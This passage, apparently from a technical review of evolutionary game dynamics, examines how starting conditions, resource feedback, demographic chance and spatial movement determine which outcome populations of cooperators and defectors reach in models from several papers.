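With σC = 0.75 and σD = 0.25, extinction is unstable. The population can settle at one of two stable states, either cooperators alone at a density of 0.84 or a mixture with 34 per cent cooperators at a density of 0.68. A saddle with 76 per cent cooperators and a density of 0.80 lies between them. Cooperation survives in this example because cooperators multiply three times as fast as defectors in an empty habitat. Tarnita and Traulsen pointed out this kind of private advantage in yeast, and a biologist would have to show that real cooperators have it.

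### Mutation and delay

If individuals mutate between the two strategies at rate μ in each direction, neither strategy can persist alone, so the population either dies out or contains both types. Roy and colleagues find both outcomes with d = 0.3, T = 1.1, σC = 0.3, σD = 0.2, a prisoner's dilemma in 30 per cent of encounters and μ = 0.02.

Extinction is stable in this case only because of mutation. Without mutation, the eigenvalues at extinction are 0 and −0.1, so the linear test is inconclusive. The next-order terms show that a few cooperators slowly increase, and the population recovers to a density of 0.55 with 96 per cent cooperators. With mutation, some cooperators turn into defectors, which decline in a sparse habitat. The eigenvalues become −0.016 and −0.124, so a very small population dies out. The stable mixture has a density of only 0.23, with 77 per cent cooperators, and the saddle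 on the boundary between its basin of attraction and that of extinction has a density of about 0.1.

A delay leaves every equilibrium where it is but can replace a constant population with a cycle. Suppose births depend on payoffs as they were τ units of time earlier, perhaps because players take time to react. In the earlier example with σP = 1.5 and d = 1.1, punishers alone then follow

dp/dt = p(t)[0.4 − 0.5p(t − τ)].

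The equilibrium at 0.8 is stable if 0.4τ is less than π/2, so the delay τ must be below about 3.9. With a longer delay, the population overshoots and oscillates. For defectors alone, the limit is about 5.2. If the delay is between these two limits, the population can either cycle around 0.8 or settle at a constant size with only defectors.

Rare defectors decline at an average of 0.02 per head over a full cycle, the same rate as at the equilibrium, because their growth rate is a linear function of the density of punishers, which still averages 0.8. But the cycle exceeds full density if τ is even slightly above its limit, because this model does not prevent overcrowding. Longer delays can lead to more complicated oscillations, including chaos, which also need to be checked for densities above the maximum.

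### Measuring basins by sampling

With three strategies and vacant space, a single path from the saddle no longer traces the whole boundary between basins, so it is easier to measure only each basin's size. Menck and colleagues call this size basin stability and define it as the share of a chosen region of starting states that leads to a given attractor.

Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out the procedure. Draw N starting states at random from the chosen region, run the equations from each until it is clear where the population ends, and count the number M that reach the attractor. The estimate of basin stability is S = M/N, and its standard error is

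√[S(1 − S)/N].

This formula does not include the number of variables. With 500 starting points, the standard error is at most about 2.2 percentage points, whether the model has two variables or 300, as in the oscillator networks that Menck and colleagues studied.

Estimating the size of a small basin takes more starting points. If a basin fills 1 per cent of the region, about five of 500 starting points will fall in it, and the standard error will be almost half of the estimate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate takes about 10,000 starting points.

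The formula also fails when all or none of the starts reach the attractor, because it then gives an error of zero. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) uses 200 starts for each part of a network and therefore applies the Agresti–Coull correction, which adds about two successes and two failures to the count. If none of the 200 starts reach an attractor, the corrected estimate is about 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

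The share of starting states that lead to a given outcome depends on the region sampled, however large the sample. In the example with punishers and defectors, about 19 per cent of all starting states without cooperators end with punishers alone. If the sample includes only states with a density below 0.1, the figure is about 30 per cent. The first figure would be relevant if all starting densities were equally likely, and the second if populations usually start from a few founders.

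Nag Chowdhury and colleagues drew their basins only for starts with a total density of 0.9. They state that the initial amount of free space does not affect their findings qualitatively, but it does change the size of the basins. Without cooperators, punishers need to make up 82 per cent of the starting population at a density of 0.9, compared with 58 per cent at a density of 0.01.

Roy and colleagues used a regular grid of 5,151 starting states, spaced 0.01 apart. About 4 per cent of them lie on the edges where one or both strategies are absent. Their maps therefore show four outcomes for the example with σC = 0.75 and σD = 0.25, although only two are possible when both strategies are present. A random sample from the whole region would almost never include a start on these edges.

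Each run also has to be long enough. The saddle between punishers and defectors has a positive eigenvalue of only 0.011, so a population that comes within 0.001 of it needs about 400 units of time to move 0.1 away. If a simulation stops earlier, the population may appear to have settled at the saddle.

Rounding errors matter most when the boundary between basins is intricate. Schultz and colleagues tested a driven pendulum whose basins have a fractal boundary, with fine structure at every scale. Changing the numerical precision changed the outcome of some runs but hardly altered the estimated size of each basin. The method failed for basins so finely interwoven that every neighbourhood of a point in one contains parts of the others. Estimates for these basins varied by up to 50 per cent. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation at a lower precision and checking that the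 result changes by less than the sampling error.

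## A growing population that uses a shared resource

Every individual uses vacant space in the same way, whatever its strategy. But with a resource such as a fish stock or a pasture, restrained users let it recover, while greedy users run it down. If each individual gains more from greed than from restraint, the resource may collapse even though everyone would be better off with it intact. Economists and biologists call this the tragedy of the commons. *Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues, 2021) models a resource and the number of its users changing together. In this model, the starting conditions determine whether the resource ends up full or exhausted.

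### Three linked equations

Let x be the frequency of cooperators, N the population size and K the carrying capacity. The letter n now stands for the level of the resource, from 0 when it is exhausted to 1 when it is full. The equations are

dN/dt = N(1 − N/K) π̄,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − N/K)(πC − πD),

dn/dt = ε n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

πC and πD are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors before crowding, and π̄ is the population average. Each entry in the payoff table is a weighted average of its value when the resource is exhausted (weight 1 − n) and its value when the resource is full (weight n). Crowding then multiplies every payoff by the same factor, 1 − N/K.

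Each cooperator restores the resource θ times as fast as each defector degrades it, so the resource grows when the fraction of cooperators, x, is above 1/(1 + θ) and shrinks when x is below it. The small constant ε makes the resource change slowly. Population size does not appear in the resource equation, so a hundred users change the resource as fast as a million users with the same mix. All payoffs are positive, so the population always grows to K, even if the resource is exhausted.

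With a full resource, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. In most of the paper's examples, a cooperator earns 4 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector earns 4.5 and 1.25 against the same opponents. With an exhausted resource, the game may be of any type. Bairagya and colleagues simulated 10,000 starting combinations of x and n for each type, with 100 founders and a carrying capacity of 10,000. In every game, some starting combinations led to an exhausted resource and the rest to a full one.

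### Selection stops when the population is full

Both outcomes are possible because the factor 1 − N/K reaches zero at carrying capacity, so the mix of strategies stops changing while the resource continues to change. The resource eventually becomes full if the final share of cooperators is above 1/(1 + θ), and exhausted if the share is below that value.

The outcome therefore depends on how far the mix changes while the population grows. Dividing the growth rate of the odds x/(1 − x) by that of N removes the crowding factor:

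d ln[x/(1 − x)]/d ln N = (πC − πD)/π̄.

Selection can act only while ln N rises from its starting value to ln K. A larger carrying capacity gives it more time.

One of the paper's examples starts with 10 per cent cooperators and a half-full resource. With an exhausted resource, cooperation pays better whatever the partner does (payoffs 3.5 and 1 for a cooperator, 2 and 0.05 for a defector). With a full one, defectors earn 7 and 2 and cooperators 4 and 1. The resource recovers when cooperators exceed 40 per cent. With 100 founders and ε = 0.1, integrating the equations gives these results:

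| Carrying capacity K | Final share of cooperators | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | about 10% | Exhausted |
| 10⁶ | about 15% | Exhausted |
| 10⁸ | about 27% | Exhausted |
| 10¹⁰ | about 41% | Full |
| 10¹² | about 52% | Full |

At first defectors gain slightly and the resource declines. Once the resource is below about 45 per cent, cooperators earn more than defectors and start to spread. If K is small, the population fills up before cooperators reach 40 per cent, and the resource runs out. If K is above about 8 billion, cooperators pass 40 per cent in time and the resource recovers.

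The paper's figure caption gives this start as x = 0.5 and n = 0.1, while the text gives x = 0.1 and n = 0.5. Only the text's values produce the switch. With the caption's values, the population starts with 50 per cent cooperators and the resource at 10 per cent. That is already above the threshold, and cooperators become more common there, so the resource also recovers when K is small.

The third outcome that Bairagya and colleagues report in this game at very large K, in which the resource settles at an intermediate level, is better understood as a long delay. At N = K, the resource stays constant at an intermediate level only if cooperators make up exactly 40 per cent of the population. If their share is slightly different, the resource drifts until it is full or empty. As K increases, the final share of cooperators gets closer to 40 per cent and the drift becomes slower. At K = 10¹⁰,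 the resource is still partly full when the simulations end, after 1,000 units of time. The states that do approach an intermediate level form the separatrix between the two basins.

### A stable equilibrium whose basin vanishes

The effect of K is clearest when the game is a prisoner's dilemma at every resource level. The share of defectors then rises throughout the growth phase, so the resource survives only if the population reaches K before cooperators become too rare. In the paper's example, θ is 2 and the threshold is one third. If a population of 100 starts with 90 per cent cooperators and the resource at 60 per cent, the resource ends up full when K is below about 3.5 million and exhausted when K is larger.

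If the resource is almost full at the start, the odds equation has an exact solution. With N₀ founders, the share x₀ of cooperators needed to save the resource satisfies

K/N₀ = 3x₀⁵(1 + x₀)⁴/(1 − x₀)⁸.

For 100 founders, this gives:

| Carrying capacity K | Share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 49% |
| 10⁶ | 65% |
| 10⁹ | 82% |
| 10¹² | 92% |
| 10²⁰ | 99% |

If the resource starts lower, the population needs an even larger share of cooperators, because defectors then gain more for each doubling of the population. As K grows without limit, the required share approaches 100 per cent for every starting level of the resource, so the basin of the full resource shrinks to nothing.

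The full-resource equilibrium nevertheless remains stable. It is really a line of equilibria, one for each final share x above one third, and the eigenvalues at each are

−ε(3x − 1), −π̄ and 0.

The first eigenvalue describes the return of the resource to full, and the second describes the return of the population to K. The zero eigenvalue means that a change in the mix of strategies at full density neither grows nor shrinks. None of the three depends on K, so linear analysis gives the same result for a carrying capacity of a thousand as for one of 10²⁰. In the forest model of Menck and colleagues, the basin also shrank while the slope stayed the same, but part of the basin always remained. Here, as K grows, almost every starting condition ends up outside the equilibrium's basin, even though the equilibrium still passes the same stability test.

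In a population of fixed size, by contrast, full cooperation with a full resource is unstable, because a few defectors grow faster than cooperators by 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. In the growing population this advantage is 0.5(1 − N/K), which is positive during growth and zero at carrying capacity. As K goes to infinity, the growth phase lasts forever and the outcomes match those at fixed size, although the eigenvalues differ.

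### What the vanishing basin depends on

The result applies to a fixed number of founders. The equations contain N and K only as the ratio N/K, so the basins in terms of x, n and N/K are the same for every K. If the population always starts with 100 individuals, raising K only lowers the starting value of N/K. If the population instead starts at 1 per cent of its carrying capacity, the share of cooperators needed when the resource is almost full is 49 per cent for any K.

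A small K saves the resource in the prisoner's dilemma because it leaves defectors less time to spread. Bairagya and colleagues suggest that a smaller population may be less able to exhaust the resource, but in their equations the number of users does not affect the resource.

The absolute size of the payoffs also matters. Bairagya and colleagues consider only positive payoffs because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the replicator equation. But adding a positive constant makes the population grow faster, which leaves less time for selection. Adding 1 to every payoff lowers the share needed at K = 10⁶ from 65 to 56 per cent.

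The most important assumption is that births and deaths balance within each strategy at carrying capacity. Argasinski and Broom criticised this way of modelling crowding because it stops all turnover in a full habitat. In most real populations, individuals keep dying and being replaced, so defectors with a higher payoff would keep spreading after the population stopped growing. The state with a full resource would then no longer be stable or have a basin of attraction.

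### Resource feedback at a fixed population size

Ito and Yamamichi (2024), in *A complete classification of evolutionary games with environmental feedback*, use the same resource equation but keep the population size fixed. They find no bistability when the full-resource game is a prisoner's dilemma. If we keep the payoffs from the example with 10 per cent cooperators but change θ to 2, the population settles at one third cooperators and a resource level of about 40 per cent. The two outcomes in the growing population therefore arise because crowding stops selection.

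With other full-resource games, however, resource feedback alone can make the outcome depend on the start. Ito and Yamamichi identify nine kinds of bistability. In one example, the players face a stag hunt when the resource is exhausted and a Hawk–Dove type of game when it is full:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2n − 1)(3 − 4x) and dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1).

The share of cooperators moves towards 75 per cent when the resource is more than half full and away from 75 per cent when it is less than half full. The population ends either with a full resource and 75 per cent cooperators or with an exhausted resource and no cooperators. The boundary between the starting conditions that lead to each outcome, called the separatrix, passes through a saddle point where one third of the population cooperates and the resource is half full. A population that starts with 10 per cent cooperators must start with the resource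 at least 74 per cent full to end with a full resource, while one that starts with 60 per cent cooperators needs it only 19 per cent full.

Ito and Yamamichi compare the yeast experiment of Sanchez and Gore with a related case in which the population ends with either an exhausted resource or a stable mixture. The paths spiral in a similar way, but in yeast the population itself dies out, which cannot happen in a model with a fixed population size.

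The resource doesn't have to change slowly for the start to matter. Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, assume that the environment matches the current share of cooperators at once. With only defectors present, the payoffs of the two strategies are swapped. If R and S are a cooperator's payoffs against a cooperator and a defector in a good environment, and T and P are a defector's, the frequency equation becomes

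dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)[(R − T)x + (S − P)(1 − x)].

If cooperation always gives a higher payoff in a good environment, the square bracket is positive. Cooperators then take over if they start as more than half of the population and disappear if they start as less than half. In a prisoner's dilemma the bracket is negative, and every mixed population settles at half cooperators.

The outcome also depends on who bears the consequences of defection. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) gives each pair of players its own environment, which is either rich or depleted. Defection has the higher payoff in a rich environment and cooperation in a depleted one. In Ito and Yamamichi's model, that combination never gives two stable outcomes, but with separate environments, full cooperation and full defection can both be stable in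 a well-mixed population. In one set of simulations, populations that started with at most 20 per cent cooperators ended in full defection, and those that started with at least 40 per cent ended in full cooperation.

If environments adjust much faster than strategies, then with the paper's parameter values neither strategy can invade the other. A cooperator among cooperators earns about 3.55 on average, while a rare defector earns 3.44 because it depletes the environments of its own pairs. Among defectors, a rare cooperator earns 0.56 and a defector 0.60. With a shared resource, by contrast, a single defector does not noticeably reduce its own payoff.

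### When changing numbers leave the basins alone

Yao and Cooney (2025), in *Spatial Pattern Formation in Eco-Evolutionary Games with Environment-Driven Motion*, study a renewable resource with low-effort and high-effort harvesters. Before adding movement, they take an existing fixed-size model and let the numbers of harvesters vary. If x is the share of low-effort harvesters, with average payoff πL, and πH is the payoff of the others, the equations are, apart from a constant for their relative speed,

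dN/dt = N(π̄ − κN),

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(πL − πH),

dn/dt = {r − a[eL n + eH(1 − n)]}(x − n).

Here κ is the strength of crowding, r the growth rate of the resource, a the efficiency of harvesting, and eL and eH the two levels of effort. The resource level n always moves towards x. At n = 0, the resource is at the level that high-effort harvesters alone would leave. Some of the resource remains at this level because even they harvest more slowly than it can grow.

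Crowding subtracts the same amount, κN, from both growth rates, so it cancels in their difference. The equations for x and n are therefore the same as in the fixed-size model, so starting population size does not affect which mix and resource level the population reaches. At each equilibrium of x and n, the population settles at π̄/κ if the average payoff π̄ is positive and dies out if it is negative.

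The starting mix and resource level can still decide whether the population survives. Suppose that when nearly everyone is a high-effort harvester, high-effort harvesters get a payoff of −0.5 and the rare low-effort harvester gets −1. When nearly everyone is a low-effort harvester, low-effort harvesters get 2 and the rare high-effort harvester gets 1.5. Both single-strategy states are then stable in x and n. Whatever its initial size, a population dies out if it approaches the high-effort state and persists if it approaches the low-effort state.

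### When changing numbers alter stability

The two treatments of crowding are special cases of the model in *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource* (Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues, 2022). In this model, each kind of encounter has its own birth rate, which depends on the resource, and its own death rate, which is multiplied by N. If all the death rates are equal, crowding cancels out, as in Yao and Cooney's model. If each death rate is proportional to the corresponding birth rate, every encounter has the same carrying capacity and selection stops when the population is full, as in the 2021 model. Otherwise, selection continues at full density and crowding helps determine its direction, much as in a density game.

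For example, suppose that low-effort harvesters with a full resource have a birth rate of 4 and a death rate of 0.001N, so their population settles at 4,000. A rare high-effort harvester among them has a birth rate of 5 but dies at a rate of 0.0015N from encounters with low-effort harvesters. Its growth rate is 5 − 6 = −1, so it cannot invade, although it could in a model without crowding. Now suppose that the low-effort harvesters' death rate is 0.0015N, and a rare newcomer has a birth rate of 3 and a death rate of 0.001N. The population settles at about 2,667, and the newcomer grows at a rate of 0.33 despite its lower birth rate.

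Bairagya and colleagues find in simulations that carrying capacities can in this way prevent an otherwise inevitable collapse of the resource, or cause one that would not otherwise happen. In this model the change does show up in the eigenvalues, because the death rates determine whether newcomers can invade. The resource feedback also produces bistability without crowding. If the resource grows faster than low-effort harvesters use it but more slowly than high-effort harvesters use it, exhaustion and a full resource can both be stable even when all carrying capacities are infinite.

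## Chance and movement: when the starting mix does not settle the outcome

In the equations so far, two populations that start with the same size and mix always end the same way. This is because the equations assume a population so large that births and deaths happen at smooth average rates, and so well mixed that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Real populations are finite, so chance affects births and deaths, and the starting state gives only the odds of each outcome. Individuals are also in particular places, so when they are not well mixed, the outcome depends on where they are as well.

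### Individual births, deaths and contests

Huang and colleagues model births and deaths as random events instead of smooth changes. Each individual gives birth at rate β and dies at rate δ, whatever the others do. Any two individuals may also compete, and one of them then dies. An individual with a higher payoff is less likely to be killed in these contests. A strategy 1 player dies in contests at rate 1/(aM) for each strategy 1 opponent and 1/(bM) for each strategy 2 opponent. For a strategy 2 player, the rates are 1/(cM) and 1/(dM). The constant M sets the scale of the population, because contests are rare when numbers are far below M.

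If M is large, random differences average out and the numbers follow

dn1/dt = n1[r1 − n1/(aM) − n2/(bM)],

dn2/dt = n2[r2 − n1/(cM) − n2/(dM)],

where r1 and r2 are each strategy's birth rate minus its death rate. These are the Lotka–Volterra equations for two competitors. If both growth rates equal r, strategy 1 alone settles at arM and strategy 2 alone at drM. The conditions for stability are the same as in the replicator equation, but a stable mixture has different proportions, because death rates depend on the inverse of the payoffs. With a = 1, b = 0.75, c = 1.25 and d = 0.5, for example, the replicator equation predicts an even mix, while these equations give 77 per cent strategy 1.

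Huang and colleagues let payoffs reduce deaths instead of increasing births because, if encounters produced offspring and competition killed everyone at the same rate, a population with one strategy would die out below a threshold size and grow without limit above it.

The simulations covered a game in which one strategy always does better, a coexistence game and a coordination game. With M = 2,000, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, single-strategy populations settle at 250 to 1,000 individuals. In all three games, simulations that began with 10 players of one strategy and 90 of the other, or with 1,000 of each, stayed close to the equations' predictions.

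### From basins to odds

Chance matters much more when the death rate δ is close to the birth rate β. While contests are rare, the probability that all descendants of m founders die out is (δ/β)^m. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.5, this is 83 per cent for a single founder and 16 per cent for ten. Even a strategy with the highest payoff at every mix will therefore usually disappear if it starts with one individual.

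In another simulation with these rates, Huang and colleagues started a coexistence game with ten players of each strategy. The equations predict a stable mixture, but of the three runs shown in the paper, one lost strategy 1, one lost strategy 2 and one lost both. By the formula above, each strategy has at least a 16 per cent chance of dying out early, and the whole population has about a 3 per cent chance.

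A coordination game shows what happens to a separatrix. With a = 2, b = 0.8, c = 1, d = 1 and equal growth rates, the equations lead to strategy 1 alone whenever it starts above one third of the population. Suppose it starts at 40 per cent, and M is so large that contests become common only after the population has grown many times over. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.5, the population can still end with strategy 2 alone:

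| Number of founders | Chance of ending with strategy 2 alone |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 36% |
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | almost zero |

The share of strategy 1 changes at random during early growth, because most founders' family lines die out and a few supply most of the later population. In a small founding group, the share can easily fall below one third before payoffs have any effect. If δ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, fewer lines die out, and the figure for 100 founders falls to about 12 per cent.

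Basins are therefore still useful for finite populations, but each one is a region where one outcome is likely rather than certain. The probability of each outcome changes gradually across the boundary, over a band that narrows as the population grows.

### Why extinction is eventually certain

In a density game or in the Lotka–Volterra equations above, extinction is unstable, so a population of any size recovers. In the random version, the population always dies out eventually. Crowding keeps it from growing beyond a certain size, and at any size there is a small chance that everyone dies before anyone reproduces, so over unlimited time this is certain to happen. Extinction requires that individuals can die of causes other than competition, because otherwise the last survivor would have no opponent and could not die.

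The wait can be extremely long. For strategy 1 alone, the average time to extinction grows roughly in proportion to

exp{aM[β − δ − δ ln(β/δ)]}.

With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.5, a population that fluctuates around 25 individuals lasts about 140 units of time on average, while one that fluctuates around 100 lasts about 45,000, roughly 300 times as long. The growth rate also matters, because a fast-growing population recovers quickly from chance declines. With δ = 0.1 instead, a population of 25 lasts several million units of time.

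The formula also explains why Huang and colleagues find cooperators less prone to extinction than defectors. The payoff a multiplies M in the exponent, so a population whose members give each other higher payoffs is larger and lasts far longer. In a model with fixed population size, a population of defectors would persist as well as one of cooperators. Even when population size can change, defectors still tend to replace cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma, leaving a population more likely to die out.

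In a snowdrift game, chance can favour cooperators. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a population of only cooperators numbers 1,000 and a population of only defectors numbers 50. Defectors can invade the cooperators, but the resulting mixture has about 964 cooperators and only 18 defectors. Random fluctuations are much more likely to eliminate the defectors than the cooperators, and once the defectors are gone, the population returns to 1,000 cooperators.

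The strategy that sustains the larger population alone can be the one more likely to die out in a mixture. With a = 1, b = 1, c = 1.5, d = 0.9 and rM = 100, strategy 1 alone settles at 100 players and strategy 2 alone at 90, but their mixture has 25 players of strategy 1 and 75 of strategy 2. Because strategy 1 has fewer players in the mixture, chance is more likely to eliminate it, leaving strategy 2 with a population of 90.

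Where extinction is stable, chance only has to push the population across the separatrix, after which the average trend carries it to extinction. In the public goods game with vacant space, with N = 8, d = 1.2 and r = 4, cooperators alone needed a density of about 0.010 to survive, or about ten individuals in a habitat with 1,000 places.

### Fluctuations around a mixture

Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, work out how far chance pushes a population that has settled near a stable mixture. In their model, payoffs affect births, and crowding lowers everyone's birth rate. They split the number of individuals playing each strategy into the value that the equations predict and a random deviation, then keep only the terms that are largest when the carrying capacity Ω is large.

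The variance in the number of players using each strategy is proportional to Ω, as simulations of individual births and deaths confirmed. In the paper's example, a player's payoff is −10 against its own strategy and 1 against the other, and the death rate is 0.1. The two strategies settle at 0.30Ω players each, with a variance of Ω/11. If Ω is 10,000, each strategy has about 3,000 players and typically deviates from this by about 30, or 1 per cent. If Ω is 100, the typical deviation is 3 out of 30, or 10 per cent, although the approximation is less reliable for such small populations.

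Wang and colleagues conclude that random fluctuations do not disrupt a stable mixture when the carrying capacity is large. This holds for small deviations, but their analysis does not measure how often a population crosses from one basin to another. The variance of these fluctuations depends on the Jacobian at the mixture, which does not determine the distance to the separatrix. Their simulated example also has only one stable outcome, so the population has no other basin to enter.

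Extending the result to large deviations can give very wrong answers. In the model of Huang and colleagues, a single-strategy population with β = 0.6, δ = 0.1 and an average of 100 individuals typically deviates from that average by about 11. A bell curve with this width would overestimate the chance of finding only one individual left by a factor of millions, because it is based on how often births and deaths occur in a full population. A sparse population has far fewer of them, so its size fluctuates much less. Finding the rate of crossings requires following the population all the way to the boundary, for example by running many simulations and recording when each one leaves its basin.

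### How unequal movement creates patches

Movement can change the outcome even in a population so large that chance has no effect. Wakano, Nowak and Hauert showed this in 2009 by extending the public goods game with vacant space to a surface on which individuals move at random and interact only with others at the same place.

Suppose cooperators and defectors are evenly spread at their stable mixture, and one place gains a few extra cooperators by chance. Everyone there earns more, so both strategies multiply. If nobody moves, the additional defectors soon reduce the cooperators' advantage, and the place returns to the stable mixture. If defectors move away much faster than cooperators, many leave before this happens, and the local cooperators keep increasing. The departing defectors exploit cooperators nearby and hold down their numbers. Small differences therefore grow into patches with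 many cooperators, separated by areas with few. This is called a Turing instability, after Alan Turing, who described the mechanism in 1952.

A population that forms patches can survive where a well-mixed one would die out. With N = 8, b = 1 and d = 1.2, a well-mixed population that contains both strategies goes extinct if the return r is below 2.366. In *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games*, Funk and Hauert (2019) explain that populations can survive below this value if defectors move faster than cooperators. Close to this value, they can survive even if both strategies move equally fast. The patches then keep changing chaotically, some growing while others collapse. If defectors move more slowly than cooperators, the patches disappear and the population has the same outcomes as a well-mixed one.

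*Ecological feedback on diffusion dynamics* (Park and Gokhale, 2019) describes five outcomes, which depend on r and on the relative speed of defectors: extinction, chaotic patches, stable patches where a well-mixed population would die out, stable patches where the strategies would coexist if well mixed, and a uniform mixture. The simulations behind this classification all start from a single disc in which each strategy has a density of 0.1, so they show which values of r allow such a colony to survive, but not how large a colony must be to survive.

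Movement may also depend on local conditions. Park and Gokhale compare two rules for defectors. Under the first, modelled on bacteria, defectors move fastest where they reproduce fastest. Under the second, modelled on human migration, they move fastest where density is very low or very high. Below the critical r, the second rule allows the population to survive over a wider range of parameters and tends to produce stripes. The first produces spots and leaves the population closer to extinction.

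In Funk and Hauert's model, individuals can move towards cooperators or away from defectors. Below the critical r, populations are more likely to survive if cooperators seek each other out or if defectors avoid each other, because both behaviours help cooperators form clusters. Defectors that pursue cooperators break up these clusters. Cooperators that flee from defectors have a similar effect, because they spread out until they are too sparse to support each other. However, strong attraction between cooperators can stop them from colonising empty areas.

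### Public goods on a network

Roy and colleagues studied the same mechanism in 2026 with separate sites instead of a continuous surface. Each of 1,000 sites holds a well-mixed population that plays the public goods game with N = 30, r = 4, b = 1 and d = 1.3. Individuals move at random along links between sites. A site has ten links on average, but a few have many more.

Without movement, every site either dies out or settles at the sparse mixture described earlier, with densities of 0.020 for cooperators and 0.102 for defectors. If the mixture is disturbed, the densities return to these values in shrinking oscillations with a period of about 14 time units. A comparatively small range of starting conditions leads to extinction, namely those with a very low density or very few cooperators.

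Linear analysis shows when movement makes the uniform mixture unstable. The Jacobian at the mixture, taken with respect to the densities of cooperators and defectors, has top row (0.245, −0.177) and bottom row (1.76, −0.387). The first entry is positive, so additional cooperators help cooperators multiply. If defectors move κ times as fast as cooperators, movement subtracts a positive number s from the first diagonal entry and κs from the second. This number increases with the rate of movement and with how much the pattern differs between linked sites.

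The trace remains negative, so a pattern can grow only if the determinant is negative. The determinant is

0.217 − (0.245κ − 0.387)s + κs².

It is negative for some s only if κ is above about 17.55. If both strategies move at the same speed, it is positive for every s and the uniform mixture remains stable.

Most of the simulations use κ = 100. At this value, small differences between sites can initially double about every five units of time. The population settles into a fixed pattern in which about 35 per cent of sites have more cooperators than defectors. The average densities in this pattern are 0.102 for cooperators and 0.167 for defectors, both higher than in the uniform mixture. The cooperators' share of the population is about 38 per cent, up from 16 per cent in the uniform mixture.

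A majority of cooperators is more than twice as common among the fifth of sites with the most links as among the fifth with the fewest, but the correlation between the number of links and a cooperator majority is only about 0.17. Roy and colleagues explain this with a simpler model in which one site exchanges individuals with an average of the whole network. At intermediate numbers of links, this site has two stable states, one with few cooperators and one with many, so similar sites can end up in different states. The simpler model takes the network's average densities from the full simulation, so it cannot explain why those densities rise.

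The whole network also shows hysteresis. When Roy and colleagues slowly increased κ from a low value, the uniform mixture lasted until about 17.55. When they lowered κ again, patterns persisted at much lower values, such as 11 and 8.6. In this range, a network that starts close to the uniform mixture stays uniform, and one that starts with a strong enough pattern keeps it. Several patterns can be stable at the same κ, so the initial arrangement also affects which one appears.

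### Which starts survive on the network

Roy and colleagues started their simulations near the uniform mixture or from existing patterns. They did not map which starting conditions lead to extinction on the network, but in some cases this can be worked out from the equations.

If every site starts with exactly the same densities, as many individuals arrive at each site as leave it, so movement has no effect. The network then survives only if a single well-mixed site would. A population that is sparse enough at every site dies out however its members are arranged, because near extinction both strategies decline at 0.3 per head and movement only evens out differences between sites.

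A population can survive with far fewer individuals if they start unevenly spread. A single well-mixed site with only cooperators needs a density of about 0.004 to survive. Suppose all the cooperators live at one site with ten links, at a density of 0.65, and the other 999 sites are empty. The average density is 0.00065, so the population would die out if it were spread evenly. At the paper's rate of movement, cooperators leave the occupied site at a rate of 0.1 per head. This has the same effect as raising the death rate there from 1.3 to 1.4, which is still below the maximum of about 3.5 that cooperators alone can survive. Enough of them reach each neighbouring site to raise a typical neighbour above the survival threshold, so the population spreads.

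The total number of individuals using each strategy is therefore not enough to predict survival on a network, just as averages were not enough in the bacterial experiment of Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues. The starting positions of any defectors matter too, because defectors can reach a colony of cooperators before it has spread.

### A resource that spreads

Patches can also form when a resource moves faster than its users. *Spatio-temporal evolution of cooperation* (Cheng, Wang and Meng, 2026) studies a renewable resource that only cooperators harvest, while defectors live off the cooperators' efforts. Each cooperator's harvest levels off when the resource is plentiful. The resource can run out, but the population cannot go extinct because the total number of players is fixed.

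Before adding movement, Cheng and colleagues find three combinations of two stable outcomes and two combinations of three. In one example with a total player density of 4 and a maximum resource level of 10, the start determines which of three outcomes follows:

| Cooperators at start | Resource at start | Cooperators at end | Resource at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 6.8 |
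| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0 |

In this model, the resource is fullest when no cooperators are left, because nobody harvests it, so a full resource is not a sign of successful cooperation. The first two starts differ only in the number of cooperators. At a resource level of 6, cooperators have the higher payoff if they make up more than about 44 per cent of the players.

Cheng and colleagues then let cooperators and the resource spread over a surface. In the example they use for most of these simulations, the uniform equilibrium has only 1.4 per cent cooperators and becomes unstable if the resource spreads more than about five times as fast as cooperators. Cooperators gain from having other cooperators nearby, but they also deplete the resource they need. A fast-spreading resource flows in from the surroundings and partly replaces what they harvest, so clusters can grow. In the resulting patterns,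 cooperators concentrate in patches where the resource is scarcer than in the surrounding area.

As the resource spreads faster, the average number of cooperators first rises and then falls. These simulations all start close to the uniform equilibrium, so they show what small disturbances can grow into. Finding out how movement shifts the boundaries between the three outcomes in the table would require simulations that start in all three basins.
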